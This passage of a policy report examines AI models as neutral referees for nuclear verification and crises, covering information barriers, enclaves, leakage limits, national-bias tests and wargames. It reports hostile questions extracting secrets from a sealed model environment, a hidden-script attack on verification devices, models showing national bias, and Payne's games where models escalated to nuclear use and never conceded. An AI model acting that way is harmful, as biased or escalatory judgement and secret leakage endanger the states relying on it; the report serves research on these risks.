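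In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier, and in June 2009 they tested two prototypes at a mock dismantlement site (UK government, 2010). Their device reads the gamma rays from a sample and passes it if the proportion of plutonium-239 is above an agreed threshold, without showing the exact figure. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, after which the team improved the analysis and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. The device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

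A pass from such a device shows little more than that the container holds the right kind of plutonium, and a plain lump would pass too. Inspectors could instead compare each object with a warhead they know to be real. The 2017 paper suggests they get one by making an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site and picking a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. A referee's answers would be as narrow as the device's, and their value would depend on how well the referee's members had chosen the question.

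### The last hand on the device

Both sides have to trust the device. The host has to certify that it cannot leak a secret, and the inspector has to authenticate it, as with shared sensor data. The UK government wants both sides to approve the equipment as meeting an agreed specification and being unable to acquire sensitive information. But each side could use its check to cheat. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that certification is an ideal time for the host to tamper with the equipment, because the host may have deep access to it, perhaps with no inspector in the room.

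New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, gave the host extensive rights over inspection equipment. An inspecting state had to send its equipment 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart, with the inspector present, and stored it in its own building between uses. This was acceptable because the equipment was a simple neutron counter, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors checked the counter themselves by holding a radioactive source near it and seeing whether the count went up.

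Vavrek and colleagues devised an attack to show what a host might do to a more complex device. A hidden script activates on the day of the inspection and counts a tenth of the gamma rays twice, so that a weapon with a tenth of its nuclear material missing still gives the expected reading. By removing that much from many weapons, the host could build up a secret stock of material. Checking the measurement program's code would not expose the script, because the script alters a standard software library that the program uses. Their defence is to run the device through a secret series of random settings before handing it over, repeat the series when it is returned, and compare the results. This caught two kinds of tampering in a laboratory trial, but they still call authentication an open problem.

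The inspector needs the device back after it has measured a warhead, but that is when the host most wants to keep or destroy it, in case it has stored secret information.

Even friendly states have struggled with this. In a 2010 exercise, British staff played the nuclear hosts and Norwegians the inspectors. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether their seals and detector would work or whether the hosts could fake a reading. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that in an American–British exercise of 2010–11, the inspecting side had not expected to have to justify its authentication tasks, and friction followed.

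Engineers have responded by making the devices simpler. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a barrier built on analogue electronics that distinguished a depleted uranium fake from an object of highly enriched uranium. It gives a good reason for avoiding modern digital chips: nobody can at present completely inspect circuits with parts smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. An AI chip has tens of billions of such parts. An AI referee would therefore face the same problem that defeated the plutonium devices, with hardware that is far harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz say that creating a computing system every nation would trust with sensitive weapons measurements is an unprecedented challenge.

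### A model as the go-between

An AI model could read documents, which a pass-or-fail detector cannot do. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, proposed using a model as a trusted third party. Their "trusted capable model environment" is a sealed setting in which a model answers an agreed question about several parties' private data and then keeps none of it.

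In an old puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without saying how much they have. To solve it with an AI model, they first agree on which model to use and on a prompt that asks it to say "first" if A, the first millionaire's wealth, is bigger than B, the second's, and "second" otherwise. They also agree that each input must be a whole number of limited size and that the output can only be "first" or "second". Each then submits a number. If the setup is sound, neither learns anything except who is richer.

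For the setting to be sound, the model must retain nothing between questions, data must move only along fixed paths, and the parties must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in place. The model must also be good enough at the task and have no biases that the parties have not agreed to. Shumailov and colleagues say that current technology only partly meets these conditions.

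The ideal version is a hypothetical chip that can run only one openly published model. The parties would X-ray it and compare the image with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory. The X-ray is the weak point, because the rest of the design depends on it. If inspectors cannot fully examine ordinary digital circuits, they cannot yet fully examine an AI chip.

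### Cryptography and enclaves

Three older methods also protect private data during a computation. One of them, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties work out an agreed result without showing anyone their inputs. In the common two-party version, the parties write the question as a circuit, a chain of simple logical steps such as "and" and "or". One side scrambles the table of results for every step and encrypts its input. The other runs its own input through the scrambled circuit without learning what any step means, and the first side unlocks the final result.

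A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince others that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. B could use one to prove that the launch point in its flight plan was inside the area it had announced, without revealing the point itself.

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor. It keeps code and data in memory separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, 2022). The parties send encrypted data, which the chip decrypts only inside the enclave.

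The table follows the contrasts that Shumailov and colleagues draw.

| Method | Suited to | What the states must trust | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | A precise question about several parties' data | Mathematics, and in some versions that parties do not collude | Size of the circuit |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precise claim by one party | Mathematics | Size of the circuit |
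| Hardware enclave | Running any program in private | The code and the chip's isolation | Size of the enclave and checking of the code |
| Trusted capable model environment | A loosely defined question about messy data | The model, the limits on data flow and the absence of memory | Running the model |

The methods also combine. A model can run inside an enclave, and this is the only practical way to build such an environment today.

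Running a language model under multi-party computation would give stronger protection, but it is slow. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for Llama2-7B, a small language model, on short passages of text. Each passage took 0.053 seconds with no protection, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation, which also sent about 39 gigabytes between the two machines. Other cryptographic systems have needed five minutes or more for each token, a word or piece of a word. Twelve seconds would be fast enough for a one-word verdict, but not for a model that must first write several hundred words of reasoning. The fastest systems also assume that each party runs the code as supplied, which rivals in a crisis might not do.

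### What a working version leaked

Shumailov and colleagues admit that a trusted capable model environment offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol computes a given function and reveals nothing more, but nobody can prove that about a question in ordinary language, because the words don't define a precise function. An enclave can also leak through side channels, physical traces such as the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. The specialised AI processors they considered, Nvidia's H100 and H200, have no mechanism for clearing private data after use, so the operator would have to switch them off and on again.

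In a small test, they also gave Gemini-1.5-Flash a thousand random networks, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, and recognised just 14% of the valid colourings. That model dates from 2024 and was small even then, so the score is weak evidence about current systems. Their observation that the model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the checking is probably more relevant today.

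In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026), Duddu and He present what they describe as the first working version. They ran three models of 7 to 9 billion weights in an enclave on a single H100. They trained each model to resist questions designed to extract secrets. A second model then checked every answer for leaks and rewrote any it flagged.

The enclave alone did not prevent leaks. In one task, several parties submitted private sets of documents and asked which categories the sets had in common. Without the extra defences, hostile questions drew out private details in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. The defences cut this to between 2% and 4%. In a related task, parties asked questions about one party's private document. An answer took about 11 seconds, or about 40 if it needed rewriting. The hardware's signed reports on what it was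 running added well under 1% to the time.

These results are encouraging for a hospital or a bank, but a nuclear state would find 2% high, and the true figure may be higher. Duddu and He counted only the secrets that an automatic tool had marked in advance, such as names, places and dates. A satellite's sensitivity might be deducible from the answer even if it appears nowhere in the text. They also excluded side-channel attacks on the enclave and assumed that every party trusts the chip's maker, giving Intel and Nvidia as examples. Moscow and Beijing would be unlikely to trust either, since both are American companies. The answers were also often imperfect. On the common-categories task, the defended models scored between 0.64 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match.

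Anyone who can see which files the machine opens when it searches an archive can guess what it is looking for, so Duddu and He's system reads every file in the same order for every question. At two to three seconds a file, comparing a launch with a thousand earlier tests would take between half an hour and an hour. That would be too slow for the first minutes of an alert, but acceptable when A wants to know the next day whether B's behaviour is unusual.

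### Matching a launch to a notified test

In a hypothetical case, state B has announced a missile test in a stretch of ocean over three days. A satellite belonging to state A detects a launch there, and A wants to know whether it is the test. The two states had agreed in peacetime on which AI model to use, on a prompt asking whether the launch in A's file matches the test in B's file, and on three allowed answers, "match", "no match" and "cannot tell".

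A submits its infrared track, which shows how precisely its satellite can track a missile. B submits its flight plan, which gives the exact launch point, planned time and heading, along with any later orders. Inside the sealed setting, the machine finds that the two launch points are 4 kilometres apart, within the satellite's 5-kilometre margin of error, and that the headings differ by one degree. But the launch came 40 minutes late. B's file contains an order to hold for high winds, and the machine has to judge whether the order explains the delay. It returns "match" to both governments at the same moment and erases the files.

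Most of this is arithmetic, which the states should do with an ordinary program that both have read, or even with multi-party computation. Only the hold order needs a language model. Limiting the model to that task also makes errors easier to trace.

B could still cheat by writing a convenient flight plan after the launch. To prevent this, B could send a hash of the plan with its original notice, and a hash of any later order when it issues one. The machine would then accept only files that match those hashes. An attack disguised as a test is harder to detect, because it would match the plan for as long as the missile followed the announced path. The question should therefore cover the latest tracking data, and "match" should lapse if the missile leaves that path.

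A could also cheat by inventing a launch and submitting a false track. If the answer was a "match", A would learn that it had guessed B's secret launch point. A signature on the track would not prevent this, because A holds the signing key. A safer system would accept A's question only after a third state's sensor had confirmed that something took off.

### How much a short answer gives away

Each honest answer also reveals something. A bit is the information gained when an answer halves the possibilities. Suppose a secret could be any of N equally likely things, and the referee picks its answer from a list of m options. The options divide the N possibilities into at most m groups. With m groups of equal size, N/m possibilities remain after the answer, and the rival has gained log₂(N) − log₂(N/m) = log₂(m) bits. Unequal groups reveal less on average, so log₂(m) bits is the most an answer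 can be expected to reveal.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but the bits add up. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. If B has a buried command post somewhere in a territory of 10 million square kilometres, twenty well-chosen questions of the form "is it north of this line?" will narrow its location to about 10 square kilometres. No one would agree to answer those questions if they were asked openly, but a patient rival could hide them inside reasonable ones about launches, alerts and accidents.

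Richer answers use up the secret much faster:

| Form of answer | Options | Most it reveals, in bits | Answers needed to single out one site in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Match, no match, cannot tell | 3 | 1.6 | 13 |
| The same, with five levels of confidence | 15 | 3.9 | 6 |
| The same, with a list of which of eight checks failed | 3,840 | 11.9 | 2 |
| 100 words of free text from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,329 | 1 |

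These are upper limits, and most answers would reveal much less. If everybody is 99% sure that a launch is the announced test, the answer carries only 0.08 bits on average, because everybody already expects "match". The limits still show a real drawback to the kind of finding a government would want, which states the referee's confidence and lists what it could not check. Officers need those details to decide how far to rely on the finding, but a leak would also be easiest to hide in them.

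The measure in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* also accounts for what a rival already knows. If spies have narrowed the command post's location to a thousand sites, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. The time an answer takes can reveal more than its words. A rival who can tell eight different delays apart gains up to three extra bits from a yes-or-no answer. Duddu and He prevented this leak by making every answer take the same time, whatever its length.

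The members would therefore need to limit the questions as well as the answers. They could agree in peacetime on a short list of permitted questions and let each state refuse any that touched a particular secret, though a refusal should count toward the limit because it also reveals information. For a fixed site, such as a buried command post, the limit would have to cover years because the site does not move between crises. Eight yes-or-no answers could narrow a million possible locations to about 4,000. For a submarine, the limit could reset every few weeks because old positions soon become useless.

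The model cannot keep the count itself because it must retain nothing between questions. A separate log, open to all members, would have to record each question and the size of its answer, but not the data. The states would also have to hold some questions in reserve, or the referee could reach its limit during a crisis.

The limit on leaked information need not be zero. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states have let inspectors work close to sensitive material. They accepted this loss of secrecy because they got something in return. A government could reasonably accept leaking a few bits a year if it believed the referee might one day stop a mistaken attack on its cities.

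## Agreeing on principles and testing for national bias

An AI referee could leak nothing and still be biased towards one state. In the matching example, the model had to judge whether an order to hold for high winds explained why state B's launch came 40 minutes late. A model that accepted such explanations more readily from state A than from state B would favour A, even with honest data. The two governments would therefore want to agree on how the model should judge, train it to judge that way, and check that it treats them alike. Methods exist for the training and for at least part of the checking. Agreeing on the principles is harder, because rivals can accept the same wording but interpret it differently.

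### Training a model on written principles

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights further so that it answers questions the way they want. Developers apply written principles at this second stage. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a method for doing this in 2022, called constitutional AI.

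To teach the referee model the principle "state uncertainty", for example, the developers give it a case, such as a launch that one satellite detected through cloud, and it drafts a finding. They then prompt it to criticise the draft against the principle and rewrite it. "B has fired a missile" might become "one sensor reports a launch, no radar has confirmed it, confidence 70%". The developers train the model on thousands of these rewrites. Next, the model writes two findings for each new case, and a second model picks the one that fits the principle better. The developers use those choices to train a scoring program, then adjust the referee model's weights until its findings score well.

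This training makes some answers more likely than others, but it doesn't impose a binding rule. The outcome also depends on how the judge model applies the principle, so a biased judge model could make the referee biased too. This is a real risk because national preferences seem to appear at this same stage of training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training. Six of the seven were close to neutral between countries beforehand, and most had clear preferences afterwards. Both governments would need to inspect the judge model and the training cases as well as the text of the principles.

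### Three principles that rivals might sign

No governments have negotiated such a list, so the three candidates here are illustrations.

"State uncertainty" is probably the easiest principle for the members to agree on, because it favours nobody in advance and they can test it. About 80% of the findings that the referee gives with 80% confidence should turn out to be right. Ordinary missile tests and space launches would provide enough cases to check this for findings about launches, but not for judgements about intentions.

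"Prefer the reading that leaves time" means that when the evidence fits two explanations, the referee should lean towards the one that lets leaders wait. This would have helped in most of the known false alarms. But it is a poor rule for findings of fact, where a neutral referee must be as ready to report a real attack as a false alarm. It also puts some states at greater risk than others, because a country with most of its missiles in known silos may lose them if it waits, while one with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait more safely. The principle is better suited to the referee's proposals for stepping back, where it would favour steps that both sides can reverse.

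"Treat like conduct alike" sounds the fairest of the three principles, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as alike. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If China and the United States each moved the same number of missiles out of their garrisons, Beijing could argue that its promise makes its own move less threatening. American officials could answer that China might break the promise. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports that China's nuclear build-up has led experts to question whether the policy will last. The principle does not settle whether the referee should take the promise into account.

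### The same words with different meanings

Deterrence is the clearest case of a word that two sides can agree on while meaning different things by it. In English it means discouraging an attack by threatening to respond. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining", as Zatsepina (2026) explains in *Waltzing into uncertainty*. It covers active steps to hold an opponent back in peacetime and war, whether military or non-military, nuclear or conventional. Ambiguity is also part of Russian doctrine, and the 2024 version aims to keep an opponent uncertain about the scale, time and place of any retaliation. Western governments, according to Zatsepina, prefer transparency.

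Suppose A and B sign a principle that the referee should not describe deterrence as aggression. During a conventional war, B then sends its nuclear missile brigades on a sudden exercise. A Russian strategist might see the exercise as deterrence in its normal sense, a step to restrain the other side before the war widens. A Western strategist might see it as escalation. Whichever word the referee uses, one party can accuse it of breaking the agreed principle. A referee that explained B's conduct clearly would also remove some of the ambiguity B was trying to create.

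Zatsepina argues that AI systems built on one side's idea of deterrence will misread the other side's signals. She bases this on doctrine and official statements, and makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI in its nuclear forces. The contrast can be overdrawn, since Western states are deliberately ambiguous too. France, for example, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons to defend its "vital interests" but doesn't publish a list of them. Still, a referee trained on English texts about deterrence would probably learn the English meaning, though it might not learn even that correctly. Benjamin Jensen, who runs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a model that treated "deterrence in the Arctic" as a matter of law enforcement. According to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025),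 its output included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

The term "human control" has a similar problem. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). Saltini found that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all rejected full automation, but that it was unclear how far their ideas of a "human in the loop" overlapped. The United States insisted that a person make the final decision. Chinese official documents did not specify what role AI might play in nuclear weapons, and how much human control Russia intended was a matter of debate.

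The November 2024 understanding between Presidents Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons settled part of this. Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) say in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that it drew a clear red line. But they also think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that the two countries still have to identify red lines for its use there. If a president with six minutes left reads the referee's finding and gives an order, a person has made the decision, which satisfies the narrowest definition of human control. The order may not satisfy a definition that also requires enough time and information to disagree with the machine.

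Shared definitions would help. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology. But a model learns from examples, so the two governments would do better to attach worked cases to every principle, with answers that both have approved. Negotiating the answers would expose disagreements about what the principles mean. Where the governments could not agree on an answer, they could train the referee to set out both readings without choosing between them.

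### Three meanings of neutrality

The parties would also have to decide what they mean by "neutral". It could mean equal treatment, where the system reaches the same finding on the same facts whichever state is involved. It could also mean equal error rates, where the system makes mistakes about each state equally often. Or a government might call a referee neutral simply because both sides accept it.

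Equal treatment can produce unequal error rates. Suppose the referee clears a missile test as harmless only when two independent sensors confirm its path. A tests its missiles near busy radars, where two sensors track 95% of the launches. B tests in remote waters, where two sensors track only 70%. The same rule leaves 30% of B's harmless tests under suspicion, compared with 5% of A's. The referee could narrow the gap by accepting confirmation from a single sensor for B, but A would object that B now faces an easier standard.

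Equal error rates can also look unfair. In the next invented example, the referee judges whether each state has broken an agreement to announce its tests. For both states, it catches 90% of real breaches and wrongly reports 5% of innocent incidents as breaches.

| In 1,000 incidents for each state | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 20 | 200 |
| Breaches correctly reported | 18 | 180 |
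| Innocent incidents wrongly reported | 49 | 40 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 27% | 82% |

A would complain that nearly three-quarters of the accusations against it were false, while B would complain that the referee accused it 220 times and A only 67 times. Better training could reduce the errors, but unless it eliminates false accusations entirely, equal error rates will still make accusations more reliable against the state that breaks the agreement more often.

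Both sides must accept a referee before anyone can use it, but their acceptance is weak evidence that it is fair. They might accept one that always divided the blame equally, even though it would have to ignore the facts to do so. They might also reject a fair one after it had found against B four times in a row. Equal treatment is the most practical place to start, because the members can test it before a crisis and without knowing the right answers.

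### The swap test

The basic test of equal treatment is to give the model a case, exchange the names of the states, and compare the answers. Let s be the score the model gives, for example the probability from 0 to 100 that an act was hostile. Then s(A,B) is the score when A acts and B is on the receiving end, and s(B,A) is the score for the same facts with the names exchanged. Over N cases, the average difference is:

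Bias = (1/N) Σ [s(A,B) − s(B,A)]

The sign Σ means that the differences are added up. A result of zero means that, on average, the names made no difference. A negative result means that the model is more suspicious of B. With four invented cases:

| Case | A acts | B acts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test starts late | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Submarines leave port | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Aircraft crosses a border | 50 | 45 | +5 |
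| Satellite link jammed | 20 | 45 | −25 |

The differences add up to −40, so the bias is −40/4 = −10. On average, the model rates the same conduct as 10 points more likely to be hostile when B is responsible.

Four cases are too few to be sure of this. The differences vary so much that the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the average, is about 6.5 points. With 100 cases that varied as much, it would fall to about 1.3. The model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Jensen and Reynolds's team put each question in their nuclear benchmark to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. Testers therefore need to run each version of a case many times before they attribute a difference to the names.

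An average can also conceal bias. If a model favours A by 20 points in naval cases and B by 20 points in cyber cases, its score over an equal number of each will be zero. The testers should report each type of case separately, along with the average size of the differences regardless of sign, which in the table is 12.5 points. A good score also doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a model that answered "50" to every question would get a perfect score.

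Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposed that both countries test any AI system that supports nuclear or crisis decisions, including for country-specific bias. They would not have to exchange weights, source code or classified data. The proposal concerned each country's own systems, but countries that jointly supervise a referee could use the same kind of test on it.

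### Why changing the names is not enough

The swap test works only if the facts stay the same when the names change, and in a realistic nuclear case they often don't. Suppose a file describes a submarine in the Barents Sea, north of Russia, firing a missile towards Kamchatka on Russia's Pacific coast. This is a normal route for a Russian test. If the tester changes "Russia" to "the United States", the file describes an American missile flying across Russia. A sensible model should rate that as much more alarming, so the difference in its scores would not be bias.

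Removing the names doesn't solve the problem either. A model could recognise Russia from the geography, and a Trident II missile narrows the owner to the United States or Britain. Even an invented name can suggest a real country. Bladon and Bent repeated their test with made-up countries, some with names that sounded Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rated Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while the French model Mistral rated "Bretherland" highest.

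Models may also notice when country labels have been swapped. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models rival national accounts of historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favoured particular national narratives. When the researchers swapped the country labels, the bias sometimes grew, and the models sometimes recognised that the labels did not fit.

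Benchmark designers deal with this by writing general scenarios or limiting which states can appear in them. The CSIS researchers, for instance, used only neighbouring states in border disputes and only states with a navy or sea access in blockade scenarios. But a scenario general enough to suit any country leaves out most of the detail that would matter in a crisis. Bladon and Bent's symmetrical scenarios excluded Taiwan and other topics on which they expected Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest.

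A better test for a referee would use matched pairs of cases, with whatever details need to change altered so that the two events are equally ordinary. The Barents Sea launch might be paired with an American submarine firing a missile from off Florida along its usual test route over the Atlantic, with the same notice period and the same quality of tracking data. Experts from both states would have to agree that the two events match, which brings back the argument over what counts as like conduct, but they could have that argument in peacetime, one pair at a time.

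### What the CSIS benchmark found

The largest early measurement came from the CSIS Futures Lab and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 expert-written scenarios, with 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. It replaced the placeholders "Actor A" and "Actor B" with real countries to produce 66,473 multiple-choice questions, all in English, about what a given state should do.

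CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. In general, the models were also less likely to recommend intervention to China and Russia than to the other three countries. The models also differed greatly from one another, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing force in about 17% of two-option cases and the smaller Llama in about 45%.

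Some scenarios applied only to certain countries, which could have produced the national differences. The researchers repeated the analysis using only scenarios shared by all five main countries and got largely the same results, so the country's name probably affected the advice. They suggest that the models may have learned a link between a country's type of government and its behaviour, but they draw no strong conclusion about the cause.

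It is less clear whom the bias favours. An American official could complain that the models push Washington towards war while advising Moscow to be patient. A Russian official could complain that they treat American force as normal. The benchmark also has no correct answers, and restraint is not always the right advice. Stefan Heumann, a German technology-policy expert quoted by Michigan Public, pointed out that the Munich agreement of 1938 looked like de-escalation at the time. The main limitation for a referee is that the benchmark tests advice to one government, and a model that gives slanted advice might still judge fairly whether a missile had left the water.

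### Newer models and other languages

The Futures Lab has since tested newer models. It added DeepSeek V3 in 2025, and CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The nuclear benchmark of August 2026 covers a later generation, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Its 76 escalation scenarios put each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the same situations. Seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

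That could be prejudice or a reasonable response to North Korea's position, since a state with weak conventional forces has more reason to rely on nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues say that such differences may be strategically appropriate and that they cannot tell from their study design whether they are. They tested models from early 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released more capable ones.

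Bladon and Bent came closer to a referee's work by asking models to judge conduct. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the defenders shoot it down. One side says the pilot made a navigation error, and the other says the intrusion was deliberate. Bladon and Bent asked the models which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably, and repeated both questions with the countries swapped. A model with a real preference should name different countries in answer to the two questions. They kept the 31 of their 79 scenarios in which this usually happened, and compared 28 pairs of countries.

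Before post-training, Qwen 2.5 was about neutral on China. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-Chinese. Six of the seven models thus moved in the direction associated with their maker's country. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so the pattern is suggestive at best, though the evidence on Qwen is much stronger. The researchers could not tell whether any developer had intended such a shift, and detecting a deliberate, hidden allegiance would need different tests. All seven models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

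Telling a model to be neutral helped only partly. When the researchers instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, the odds in China's favour on who had acted more justifiably fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. Salnikov and colleagues also found that such simple instructions had a limited effect.

The language of the case made a large difference for some models. Mistral disfavoured France by about 4 to 1 in English but favoured it by about 1.6 to 1 in French. This comparison is shaky because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers in English, against 60% in French. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven models towards China, but the researchers could not rule out chance. A study by Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a strike in nuclear scenarios far less often when they reasoned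 in Japanese than in English.

A referee would receive files in several languages, so it matters whether its judgment changes with the language of the file or of the question. Mistral's strong preference against China almost disappeared when Bladon and Bent gave it the scenario in Chinese and only the question in English. Translating the question alone had a smaller effect. Two governments that agreed on the exact wording of every question could therefore still get different findings depending on whose language the evidence was in. The members would need to run each test case in every language the referee accepts and compare the findings. Bladon and Bent used English, French and Chinese, so their results don't show how models judge a case file in Russian.

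## How current models judge crises and advise mediators

An AI referee could treat both states alike and still judge badly. Most of the evidence on how language models judge nuclear crises comes from games in which a model plays a national leader rather than a referee. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran one of the most detailed of these games and found that three well-known models readily threatened and used nuclear weapons and never made a concession. Later experiments suggest that the rules of the game caused at least part of this behavior. Fewer researchers have tested models as mediators, and their results are mixed.

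### The first simulations

In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had AI models run rival nations in a simulated conflict. Each day, the models wrote up to 250 words of reasoning and then chose actions ranging from private messages to cyberattacks and nuclear launches, according to a policy brief from HAI, an AI research institute at Stanford University. A separate model summarised the consequences. Each game started either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The models, which included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, readily escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

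Another game that year compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. In a 2024 study that Jensen and colleagues cite, Shrivastava and colleagues measured inconsistency. They had models describe their decisions in a military crisis in free-form text, and found that answers to the same question often differed in substance.

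Developers have long since replaced all of these models. Payne objects that such studies mostly used one-off decisions or simplified games, so a model could not build a reputation or learn from its opponent's behaviour.

### How Payne's game works

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

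Each turn, each model first assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces an intended action and chooses its actual action, which may be different. Both sides move at the same time. Each has a record of what its opponent announced and did over the last five turns, and serious deceptions stay on that record longer.

The models picked their moves from an escalation ladder with 30 options, an idea Payne took from the American strategist Herman Kahn. Payne numbered the options, but the models saw only the descriptions.

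| Level | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic restraint |
| 0 | All forces return to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps, from formal protests to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals, including a test explosion and a threat against the opponent's forces |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear strikes, mainly on military targets |
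| 850 and 950 | Two levels of threat against cities |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

After each turn, the side that escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. At level 125 and above, each move has a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model chose. These accidents represent unauthorised actions and technical failures. Only the side that had the accident learns that the move was unintended.

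### What the 95% figure counts

Accounts of the study differ on whether its best-known figure, 95%, refers to nuclear signalling (alerts, threats and demonstrations) or nuclear use. King's College London applies it to signalling in the headline *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Axios applies it to nuclear use, and Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives both versions. Payne also gives both in the paper, writing in one passage that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and in another that tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with nuclear weapons intended for the battlefield, occurred in 95% of games.

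The two statements are compatible. The 21 games had two players each, or 42 in all. Payne's rates for the individual models imply that 41 players reached the signalling level, so both players did in 20 games, or 95%. The rates also imply that 32 players reached level 450, where nuclear strikes begin. If at least one player did so in 20 games, then both did in 12 of them and only one did in the other eight. The remaining game must be the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself, because neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

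The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne counts everything from level 450 upwards, but levels 850 and 950 are threats, and three times a model made such a threat before anyone had carried out a strike. Payne also counts games rather than moves, so a single strike is enough for a game to count. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post critical of the study, uses Payne's chart to point out that no model chose level 450 or above in more than 11% of its moves.

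Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose levels 725 and 950, and the accident rule raised them to 1000. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The closest they came was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of moves. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, writes that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though he had reminded them of its effects.

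### Deadlines and differences between models

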